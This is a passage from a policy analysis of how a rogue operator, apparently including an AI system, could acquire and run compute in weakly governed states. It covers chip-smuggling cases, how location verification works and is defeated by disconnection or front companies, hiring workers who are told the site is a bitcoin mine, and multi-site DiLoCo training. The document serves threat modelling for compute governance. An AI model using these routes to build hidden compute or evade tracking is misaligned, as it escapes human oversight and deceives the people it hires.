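| Florida property company, four people charged in November 2025 | 400 A100s | 0.4 MW |
| "Operation Gatekeeper", guilty plea in December 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | 3 MW |
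| Three people charged in March 2026 | 750 servers ordered for $170 million | 10 MW |
| Sales to Russia through an Indian drug company | nearly 9,000, worth $300 million | 15 MW |
| Megaspeed | up to 50,000 missing | 120 MW |
| Supermicro co-founder, indicted in March 2026 | about 80,000 | over 150 MW |

### What a weak state lacks

China was an unusually good market for smuggled chips. Its technology companies could pay $100 million for a single order, and its law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors there in 2024. With so many buyers, a broker could find another customer if a deal fell through. The buyers had engineers who could turn a shipment into a working cluster. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a senior American official said the AI company DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell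 chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia.

A rogue operator in a weakly governed state would have none of this around it. It would have to arrange the whole purchase from abroad, and if its payment didn't arrive, the broker would have no other buyer nearby for the chips. Its suppliers would also be taking a risk to serve one customer rather than a whole industry.

But the operator would need far fewer chips. Even a 10 MW site full of Blackwell chips would hold 9,000 H100e, about 1.4 percent of the median estimate for chips smuggled into China. In an unlisted country, the operator might not have to smuggle them.

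The Russian purchase is the most useful comparison, because a sanctioned buyer outside China obtained enough chips for more than 10 MW. It took about six months, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald and Fist cite. Russia has a large state budget and long practice at getting round sanctions, so its purchase is weak evidence of what a militia could manage. But a black market in one country can supply its neighbours. Customs data show that shipments of American chips of all kinds from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022.

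### The size of the order

The next table converts the reference sites into H100 servers, with eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack.

| Facility power | H100s | Servers | Racks | Weight of servers | Price new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 590 | 74 | 18 | 10 tonnes | $12–24 million |
| 10 MW | 5,900 | 740 | 184 | 100 tonnes | $120–240 million |
| 100 MW | 59,000 | 7,400 | 1,840 | 1,000 tonnes | $1.2–2.4 billion |
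| 1 GW | 590,000 | 74,000 | 18,400 | 10,000 tonnes | $12–24 billion |

Blackwell chips come in denser racks of 72, and each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes. A 1 MW site would need five of these racks and a 1 GW site about 5,000. Smuggled chips can cost more than the table suggests. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s in servers came to $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the 1 MW site's hardware would cost about $30 million. But Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in China were generally not much more expensive than legal ones in America.

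Physical bulk is a minor obstacle until the site is very large. One big cargo plane could carry the servers for 10 MW. The 100 MW site would take about ten flights and the 1 GW site about a hundred, not counting cooling equipment or transformers.

Most of these orders would take up very little of the world's AI chip output. If chip companies sell about 30 million H100e in 2026, a 1 MW site of Blackwell chips would use 16 minutes of that output, a 10 MW site less than three hours, a 100 MW site a little over a day, and a 1 GW site 11 days.

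Sellers look at the customer as well as the quantity. The order for 2,400 H100s, enough for about 4 MW, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. One Chinese dealer told *The New York Times* that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so the 590 chips needed for a 1 MW site would have taken two or three ordinary orders. An order therefore seems to start attracting the manufacturer's attention somewhere between 1 MW and 10 MW. That threshold has probably risen since 2024, because legitimate customers now buy much more.

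In a country with few AI chips, a smaller order would stand out. Africa probably had under 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so a 10 MW Blackwell site would have added at least 9 percent to the continent's supply.

A 100 MW order attracts attention even when it is legal. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani previously owned. The rules at the time allowed the deal, but journalists found out about it and Congress discussed it. An unknown company ordering chips for 1 GW would be asking for more than most national governments have ever bought.

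### Chinese chips, used chips and front companies

Nvidia's checks don't cover Chinese-made chips, and a site in Inner Mongolia already runs about 78,000 H100e of Huawei hardware. But China doesn't make enough of these chips for its own companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that American officials estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The best of these, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to an H100. A 100 MW site would need almost 30 percent of that output, and a 10 MW site would need 3 percent. Production is growing, but a lack of domestic high-bandwidth memory limits it. Beijing could still spare a few thousand chips for a friendly government, and would know exactly where they were.

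Buyers could also turn to second-hand chips, since millions of H100s are now two or three years old. Few owners have much reason to sell them cheaply, because an H100 that rents for $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year, not far below its original price. Export rules apply to used chips too, but their sellers are harder to supervise than Nvidia's distributors. Used chips may also come without a warranty, which matters more in a place with no local supply of parts.

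In an unlisted country, a front company could buy new chips under the same legal rules as any other cloud start-up. The November rule requires sellers to look for links to China and other embargoed countries, which a rogue operator may not have. The company would need a plausible business and a real building, because Nvidia inspects some sites after delivery. These requirements are modest for a 1 MW site, but at 100 MW, lenders, suppliers and the local power company would all want to know who was paying.

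### Checking a chip's location

A computer on the internet can test how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance (km) = reply time (milliseconds) × 100

If a reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 km away. Replies to several trusted servers narrow the area. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so another machine can't easily answer for it. Slow connections make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer.

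Suppose a company buys chips for a data center in Frankfurt and someone moves them to Myanmar, about 8,000 km away. Their replies to a trusted server in Frankfurt would then take at least 80 milliseconds instead of the expected one or two. The check would expose the move without a visit to Myanmar.

Location verification works less well for chips that are supposed to be in a poor country. There may be no trusted server nearby, and local traffic may travel through Europe. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds is consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth. Even under good conditions, the method is accurate only to about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't tell neighbouring data centers apart. It also can't show who is using a chip. A front company that bought chips for a building in Nairobi and kept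 them there would pass every test, whatever it ran on them.

An operator could also disconnect the chips. The authorities could tell from the missing replies that something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that location checks are affordable and would produce useful leads, but have serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections, which nobody could carry out in a town run by a militia.

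Nvidia already offers some of this technology in a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and which now covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of these are Blackwells, they make up only about half a percent of the world's compute. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no starting date. The tool depends on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell chips and their successors, the Vera Rubin generation, and not on the H100.

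The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring chip tracking. In March, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random because owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. The bill would apply to chips only when someone exports or transfers them, so it would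 not cover the millions already abroad as long as they stayed with their owners.

### How far chips decide the question

Many supporters of export controls regard chips as the one input that a rogue operator can't improvise, since only a few companies can make anything like Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while diesel generators are easy to buy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the ability to deny people chips among the reasons for compute governance.

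Smuggling is unlikely to supply a 1 GW site. A site that size using Blackwell chips would need the equivalent of 900,000 H100s, more than the median estimate of everything smuggled into China in two years. Only the Supermicro case and perhaps the Megaspeed case were large enough to supply a 100 MW site, and both involved established companies with direct access to suppliers. Chips for a 10 MW site are obtainable, but trying to get them is risky. Russia has obtained more than that amount, while the people who tried to order 750 servers are facing charges. Dealers have sold enough chips for a 1 MW site many times over.

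Critics of the controls, by contrast, conclude from the same cases that the rules hardly matter because chips leak so freely. Ansari points out that the rules assume regulators can check how buyers use chips and detect diversion through other countries, but don't give them the means to do either. In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Yet smugglers may have moved only 3 percent of the world's compute to even the richest black market. An operator that wanted to keep pace with its opponents would also have to repeat the purchase every year or two, risking getting caught each time.

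Detecting smuggled chips after delivery may matter more in a weak state than it has in China. Investigators usually uncovered the Chinese schemes after the chips had arrived, beyond the reach of American officials. A site in Libya or Myanmar would remain vulnerable after delivery if any of its suppliers talked. Prosecutors who arrested a broker would learn roughly where the hardware was, and other governments could then cut the site's power, fuel or cables.

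## Builders, technicians and spare parts

Imported chips need people to install them and keep them running. A 1 GW site takes thousands of builders and a few hundred permanent staff. A small crew could build a 1 MW site from prefabricated units, and about a dozen people could run it. After a year without new parts, a cluster might still have more than 90% of its chips working, or it might have lost the use of half of them, depending largely on its technicians.

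### Building crews and permanent staff

The best figures on construction workers come from OpenAI's site at Abilene, which will need 1.2 GW when complete, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers there every day, or about 5,300 per gigawatt. OpenAI had earlier estimated 14,000 construction jobs for a 5 GW campus, or 2,800 per gigawatt (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Abilene has 129,000 residents but too few builders, so the developer, Crusoe, brought in workers from across the country, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a Bloomberg film.

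Far fewer people stay on once construction ends. Crusoe promised 357 permanent jobs at Abilene, and Construction Owners puts the number at about 300. Gizmodo reported an early figure of only 57. Oracle's figure is nearly 1,700, but it includes a nearby expansion.

Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, divides operating staff into facility, IT and security groups. Facility staff include high-voltage electricians, who maintain the substation and generators, and cooling engineers, who look after pumps, fans and water. IT staff replace broken parts and keep the network and cluster software working.

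Small sites need more staff per megawatt because some jobs have to be covered at all hours. One post staffed around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. Ascierto, Brown and colleagues note in *The people challenge* (2021) that every data center needs an electrician and a hardware technician, although one person may do several jobs at a small site.

| Facility power | Builders at peak | Facility staff | IT staff | Guards |
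|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10–20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 5–10 |
| 10 MW | 50–100 | 8–12 | 6–10 | 10–20 |
| 100 MW | 300–550 | 20–30 | 20–30 | 20–40 |
| 1 GW | 3,000–5,500 | 100–150 | 100–150 | 50–100 |

The builder figures for the two larger sites are based on the Abilene and OpenAI ratios. The other figures are rough estimates, and the 1 MW row assumes prefabricated units and technicians who live on site and respond to alarms at night.

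Electricians may be the hardest people to find. In Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues' *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, more than half of operators struggled to find qualified candidates, and the need for electrical skills was growing. Power problems were the most common cause of serious outages. But mines, ports and power companies in poor countries employ high-voltage electricians too, and Ascierto and colleagues found that experience can replace a degree in most data center jobs.

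### How often the hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most of the others were software bugs and network faults.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts the record to one failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. A month has about 730 hours, so:

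interruptions per month = number of chips × 730 ÷ 50,000

Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). That is about 40 percent below the Llama 3.1 run, which had 3.8 with eight chips to a server. The improvement may not hold for larger clusters, since at 100,000 GPUs Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, or nearly three times as many per server as in the 32,000-GPU job.

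| Facility power | Interruptions per month, Llama 3.1 rate | Hardware-related | Interruptions per month, newer rate | Parts needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1–4 |
| 10 MW | 86 | 67 | 52 | 12–43 |
| 100 MW | 860 | 670 | 520 | 120–430 |

The last column assumes that between one in seven and half of the interruptions at the Llama 3.1 rate need a new part. The low figure comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which followed 128 second-hand GPUs for a year. Of 58 incidents, eight required replacement hardware, and only one of those required a new GPU. Most of the other 50 incidents needed just a restart or reboot.

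Failures in large training jobs seem more likely to need repairs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites data from ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 percent of failures, compared with 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. IBM's clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those are percentages of servers, 15 to 37 servers would break each month at a 10 MW site, close to the range in the table.

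At the Llama 3.1 interruption rate, a training run would stop every eight or nine hours at 10 MW and every 50 minutes at 100 MW, but it can resume from saved progress. Meta's 32,000-GPU job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training, and the Llama 3.1 run needed significant manual intervention only three times.

Hardware repairs take little labor. If each fault needs two hours of hands-on work, repairs would occupy less than one full-time worker at a 10 MW site and about eight at a 100 MW site.

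GPU clusters also need reliable monitoring. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines a university cluster with 1,168 GPUs, where one memory fault lasted 17 days because monitoring failed to trigger a reset. The cluster also had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, caused by network and storage faults, maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, rather than by GPU errors.

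### A cluster without spare parts

An operator cut off from suppliers would gradually lose chips. SpaceDaily reports that Meta's data imply an annual failure rate of 9 percent. The Llama 3.1 record gives this figure if each of the 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults ruined a chip, but that assumption is probably too pessimistic. In Meta's newer data, the same two categories come to about 3 percent a year.

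The skill of the technicians matters as much as the failure rate. When one GPU in an eight-GPU server breaks, the other seven may still work, and a good technician can use them to repair other servers. If the staff can only switch off each broken server, the site loses eight GPUs for every one that fails. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that only GPUs fail and no replacements arrive.

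| Chips failing per year | What the staff do | Capacity after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Reuse working chips | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 3% | Switch off the whole server | 78% | 61% | 48% |
| 9% | Reuse working chips | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| 9% | Switch off the whole server | 47% | 22% | 10% |

Experience elsewhere fits the lower failure rate better. Goedecke quotes an online comment about an academic cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which was introduced in 2020. Heat, dust and unstable power could raise the failure rate at a remote site.

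The operator could also buy extra hardware at the start. The DumpsterCluster team kept 10 percent spare capacity, which would cover one to three years of chip failures at these rates. For a 10 MW site, that is 590 more H100s, costing at least $12 million and subject to the same trade controls as the original chips.

Slow deliveries increase the number of spares a site needs. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of 125,000 servers needs only 480 spares if replacements take a day. With a three-month wait, the same method gives 43,200, or about a third of the cluster. The method assumes every failure needs a new server. If only one in seven does, the three-month figure drops to 5 percent of the cluster.

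Some new chips also fail early. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned collection of notes, quotes the analyst Dylan Patel saying that 15 percent of Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. At that rate, a 1 MW Blackwell site, which has about 360 chips, would lose about 54 unless the seller tested them before shipping or honoured the warranty.

### Foreign contractors and prefabricated sites

Weakly governed states have long imported the skills to build large projects. The Italian company Webuild built Ethiopia's Blue Nile dam, and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE built many of Africa's mobile networks. In northeastern Congo, where armed groups are active, the Kibali gold mine has three hydropower stations with a combined capacity of about 43 MW. Congolese contractors did most of the work on the newest one, so some of these skills are now available locally.

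The bitcoin mines that private firms built in Ethiopia are a closer comparison. AI servers are harder to install than mining rigs, but their networks and liquid cooling depend more on a few specialists than on a large workforce.

Contractors leave when the danger becomes too great. China evacuated about 35,000 of its citizens from Libya in 2011, many of them construction workers. TotalEnergies withdrew its staff from a $20 billion gas project in Mozambique after insurgents attacked a nearby town in 2021, and work stopped for more than four years. A half-built 100 MW site could face the same delay.

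A large contractor also has bank accounts, other customers and a home government to consider, so it would probably turn down a client it knew was defying the major powers. A front company might still hire it, but the contractor would then have the building plans, and hundreds of its workers would know where the site was.

Prefabrication reduces the number of people who have to come to the site. Factory workers install and test the racks, pipes and wiring in a shipping container. A crew at the site then lays a concrete base and connects electricity, cooling and fiber. At the average power capacity of Crusoe's bitcoin containers, a 1 MW site would need two containers, a 10 MW site 17 and a 100 MW site about 170. In 2025 the American company Armada introduced a container of about 1 MW designed for AI chips. Containers make the smallest site much easier to build, but a 100 MW site would still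 need a large substation and high-voltage electricians to build it.

### AI guidance and human hands

An AI system running in the same building could watch through a technician's camera and explain each repair, even if the site lost its internet connection.

The best recent evidence comes from Google. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the faulty component in a machine with more than 100 replaceable parts. The system combines test results with a map of how the parts connect, then prescribes a repair for a technician to carry out. The machine is tested again after the repair, and the process repeats if it fails. After too many attempts, the case goes to a human expert. Many faults can be fixed just by removing a part and plugging it back in.

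The system ran for six months in more than 50 clusters and reduced downtime on GPU machines by 18.3 percent compared with Google's existing repair rules. This is good evidence that AI can take over much of the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it can coach a beginner, because Google's technicians already knew how to handle the hardware. The system also learned from Google's own repair records and from faults labelled by experts, which take many months to collect for each type of machine.

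Unfamiliar hardware needs more expertise. When Meta began training on AMD chips, its engineers had to solve new problems with memory and with errors that corrupt results without causing a crash. The failure rate has since fallen to less than half its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Much of this is software work, which a capable AI operator might do better than anyone it could hire locally.

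High-voltage work is less suited to remote instruction. A beginner who installs a network card incorrectly can try again, but a mistake in a substation can kill the worker or destroy a transformer that takes years to replace. An operator would therefore want at least one experienced electrician on site, even with excellent AI guidance.

Robots might eventually replace some of the technicians. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that a 1 MW data center in space would need 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year, including planned upgrades, or about a third of one person's working time. But the design depends on standard cartridges made for robots to handle, and Turyshev warns that ordinary replaceable parts may be out of a robot's reach. A rogue operator buying normal servers would therefore still need people to maintain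 them.

An operator could instead leave broken machines where they are. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Scotland and left them untouched for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. These were ordinary cloud servers, which run much cooler than AI chips, but the experiment shows that computers can run for years without repairs if their power and cooling keep working.

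### What workers know and what they can stop

Builders and technicians don't need to know whom they work for. An AI system could hire them through a front company and tell them the site was a bitcoin mine or a cloud business, but it could not hide the location from them. A 100 MW site would have hundreds of former builders and up to 100 staff, any of whom might talk. This is one reason Rahman (2026) recommends whistleblower programs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

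How long a site could run without its workers depends mostly on its power supply. A 10 MW diesel site with a week's fuel would stop after about a week without deliveries. Even with deliveries, its generators would need new oil and filters every few weeks. A site with dry coolers, powered by solar panels or a reliable grid, might run for months before a pump failed or dust blocked the fans.

A distant operator would find it hard to prevent theft. A single H100 is worth many times a technician's annual pay in most poor countries. At a 1 MW site, 18 to 53 chips a year would fail anyway, so a technician could steal a few and report them as broken. The operator would see only that the chips had stopped responding. A human operator could send a trusted partner to check, but an AI system would have to rely on cameras and other people it had hired.

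The operator can afford to pay well. Fifteen people at $3,000 a month would cost $540,000 a year, while a 1 MW site's chips could earn about $10 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Good wages would reduce the temptation to steal or leave, but a hostile government could offer more. It could also threaten foreign specialists with arrest when they went home, or ask the local commander to keep them away from the site. At a 1 MW site, it might need to persuade only one of about a dozen people to turn off the main switch.

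## Splitting the work across several small sites

An operator that can't find 25 MW in one place might find 5 MW at each of five sites. The small sites could run as many copies of a model as one large site with the same chips. They could also train a new model together, but they would need more chips or more time than a single site would. The largest published training runs over ordinary internet links are far smaller than those used for leading models.

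### Running copies at separate sites

A group of 32 H100s can run copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro without exchanging data with other groups, so the groups don't need to be in the same building. Five 1 MW sites could together run about 6,000 copies in the low case, the same number as one 5 MW site. Copies at different sites can cooperate by sending each other text, which takes very little bandwidth.

Spreading a single copy over several sites is much slower, because every token has to pass through each site in turn. BigScience's *Petals*, a network that runs large models on volunteers' computers, produces up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, about an eighth of the speed assumed earlier for one copy. An operator that can afford four servers per site has no reason to split a copy this way.

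Reinforcement learning, which an operator could use to improve a downloaded model, is also fairly easy to split. Much of the work is running copies of the model that attempt tasks, and only the results and occasional new weights have to travel between sites. Rahman expects this stage to suit scattered chips better than the initial training on text, as do Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. The evidence so far is mixed. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained this way, seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues can't tell whether splitting the work caused this.

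### What chips exchange during training

Developers usually train several copies of a model at once, a method called data-parallel training. Each copy processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much to adjust every parameter. The chips average the gradients and apply the same adjustment to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A long run has many thousands of these steps.

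The gradient for a model with 72.7 billion parameters takes up 145 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Sending it over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take more than three hours, while computing one training step might take 40 seconds.

Large companies get around this by connecting their data centers with extremely fast links. The biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). *Multicluster training*, a web page that collects such cases, reports that Google trained Gemini across several sites and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began renting out two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The link carries 136 terabits per second, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), which is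 over a million times the capacity of a 100 Mbit/s connection. It needs 12 strands of unused fiber between the two buildings, which an operator with sites in several poor countries is unlikely to find.

### DiLoCo step by step

Distributed training means training one model across several sites joined by ordinary long-distance links. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

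1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result shows how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the result.
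5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins the next round.

With DiLoCo, the sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so they send H times less data. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters at eight simulated sites, with H set to 500. Its perplexity, a measure of text prediction in which lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9 percent worse. But the largest model they tested had 400 million parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 7,000 times as many.

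Compression saves more bandwidth. In the method used for Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes. It rounds each one to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than the uncompressed 32. The site keeps whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

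Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the time sites spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in parts while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a method in which a central program merges updates as soon as enough have arrived, so the run can continue when some sites are slow or offline. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single tightly linked cluster did useful work 40 percent of the time. Splitting it into eight independent groups raised this to 80 percent. The paper's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

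### What teams have trained over the internet

Covenant-72B is the largest published model trained over the internet with a method of this kind. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part at some point. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges.

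The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues suspect the differences come mainly from the training text and methods, not from splitting the work.

The paper also reports that exchanges took only 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time training. The 70-second figure doesn't fit the stated connection speeds of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. Each compressed update would be about 2 GB, which would take 145 seconds to upload. Downloading the other 19 updates would take another ten minutes. The participants probably had much faster connections, so the run is weaker evidence about training over slow links than it first appears.

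The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Its roughly 160 chips would have fitted in a single 1 MW site. No larger run over ordinary internet links seems to have followed. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which trained for 40 days on machines from 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards. But its size and amount of training text imply only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

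In August 2026 Marin, an open project with data center hardware, began training a model with 535 billion parameters and planned to finish in about three months (Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 racks of Blackwell chips and will need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times as much as Covenant-72B. Those racks would need only a little over 2 MW.

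### Rahman's model of many tiny sites

Rahman's May 2026 model estimates how much further distributed training could go. It assumes that governments require registration of every cluster above 16 H100e, the strictest limit in any published proposal, and that a developer keeps each site within that limit. Sixteen H100s draw about 27 kW. The model also assumes that each site has a 100 Mbit/s connection and that the developer has up to 740 days.

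The model multiplies the chips' raw output by an efficiency factor, which is itself a product of penalties:

efficiency = interval × compression × divergence × model splitting

The interval penalty reflects how far the copies drift apart between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters and exchanges every 50 steps, it is 0.91. The compression penalty is only about 1 percent, a figure Rahman takes from Covenant-72B. The divergence penalty is usually the largest. Copies trained on different text may improve in different ways, and their average can be worse than any single copy. This factor ranges from 0.90 with few sites to 0.15 with many. The last penalty applies only if a model is too big for one site's memory and has to be split across several.

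The table shows the cheapest way to reach each total in Rahman's simulations. Costs include servers and networking but not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 26% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
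| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The efficiency in the last row is misleadingly high. If that row's 75,000 H100s ran at the chip speed that fits the smaller cases, they could do about 15 times as much computation in two years. They presumably spend most of their time waiting for data, because each copy of the model is spread over two sites.

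Quality-adjusted compute corrects for another weakness of small sites. Any amount of training compute has an ideal balance between parameters and training text. A tiny site can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one on far more text, which brings diminishing returns. In the 10²⁶ case, the model has 180 billion parameters and is trained on 51 times the ideal amount of text. A well-balanced run at a single site could produce an equally good model with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a 10 MW site could supply in about two months. Between the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ rows, raw compute rises tenfold and cost rises more than 120-fold, but quality-adjusted compute rises only about threefold.

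Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for models trained on only moderately more text than the ideal. Developers often train models this way on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An operator that wanted to run many copies might do the same.

Faster connections reduce the cost considerably. The next table gives Rahman's estimates for 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
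|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

With 100 Mbit/s connections between sites, distributed training costs about three times as much as training at one site. Network latency hardly matters because it is tiny compared with the time needed to send an update.

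All these results extrapolate well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B was a useful check, but it used only about a twentieth of the compute in the 10²⁵ row. Rahman thinks the finding that scattered sites can exceed the legal thresholds is robust, but that the exact figures above 10²⁶ are very uncertain.

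The 740-day figure is also generous, because it assumes that an international agreement has slowed AI progress. At today's pace, Rahman's formula gives a limit of four and a half months, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. In that time, the 34 sites in the second row would complete less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Five sites of 5 MW

An operator in weakly governed states might not have to stay below 16 H100e, because there may be nobody enforcing such a limit. Suppose it has one 5 MW site in each of five countries, with 4,500 H100e of Blackwell-class chips per site, and wants to train a trillion-parameter model using 10²⁶ FLOP. Each site has enough memory for the whole model. If all the chips were in one 25 MW data center, the run would take about 130 days.

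Each site's update would be about 27 GB with the same compression as Covenant-72B. The connections in the table are assumptions. The fourth connection uses the average Chinese speeds that Rahman quotes, and the fifth uses two satellite terminals. The interruptions resemble past ones in Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia and elsewhere.

| Site | Upload speed | Time to send one update | Interruptions during the run | Training time lost |
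|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 Gbit/s | 4 minutes | 9 hours of power cuts a month | 1% |
| B | 200 Mbit/s | 18 minutes | off for 5 hours every evening | 21% |
| C | 200 Mbit/s | 18 minutes | a 5-day internet shutdown | 2% |
| D | 47 Mbit/s | 78 minutes | 2 months with 23% of its power | 19% |
| E | 30 Mbit/s | 2 hours | 2 weeks without fuel | 6% |

If every site can download at 200 Mbit/s or more, each can fetch the other four sites' updates in under 75 minutes. The sites could therefore exchange a full update every two hours. If each site processes 8 million tokens per step, it would complete about 270 steps between exchanges, which is within the range that worked for Douillard and colleagues' small models. The sites would have to send the update in parts while they kept training, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Without compression, an update would be 4 terabytes, and site E would need 12 days to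 send it.

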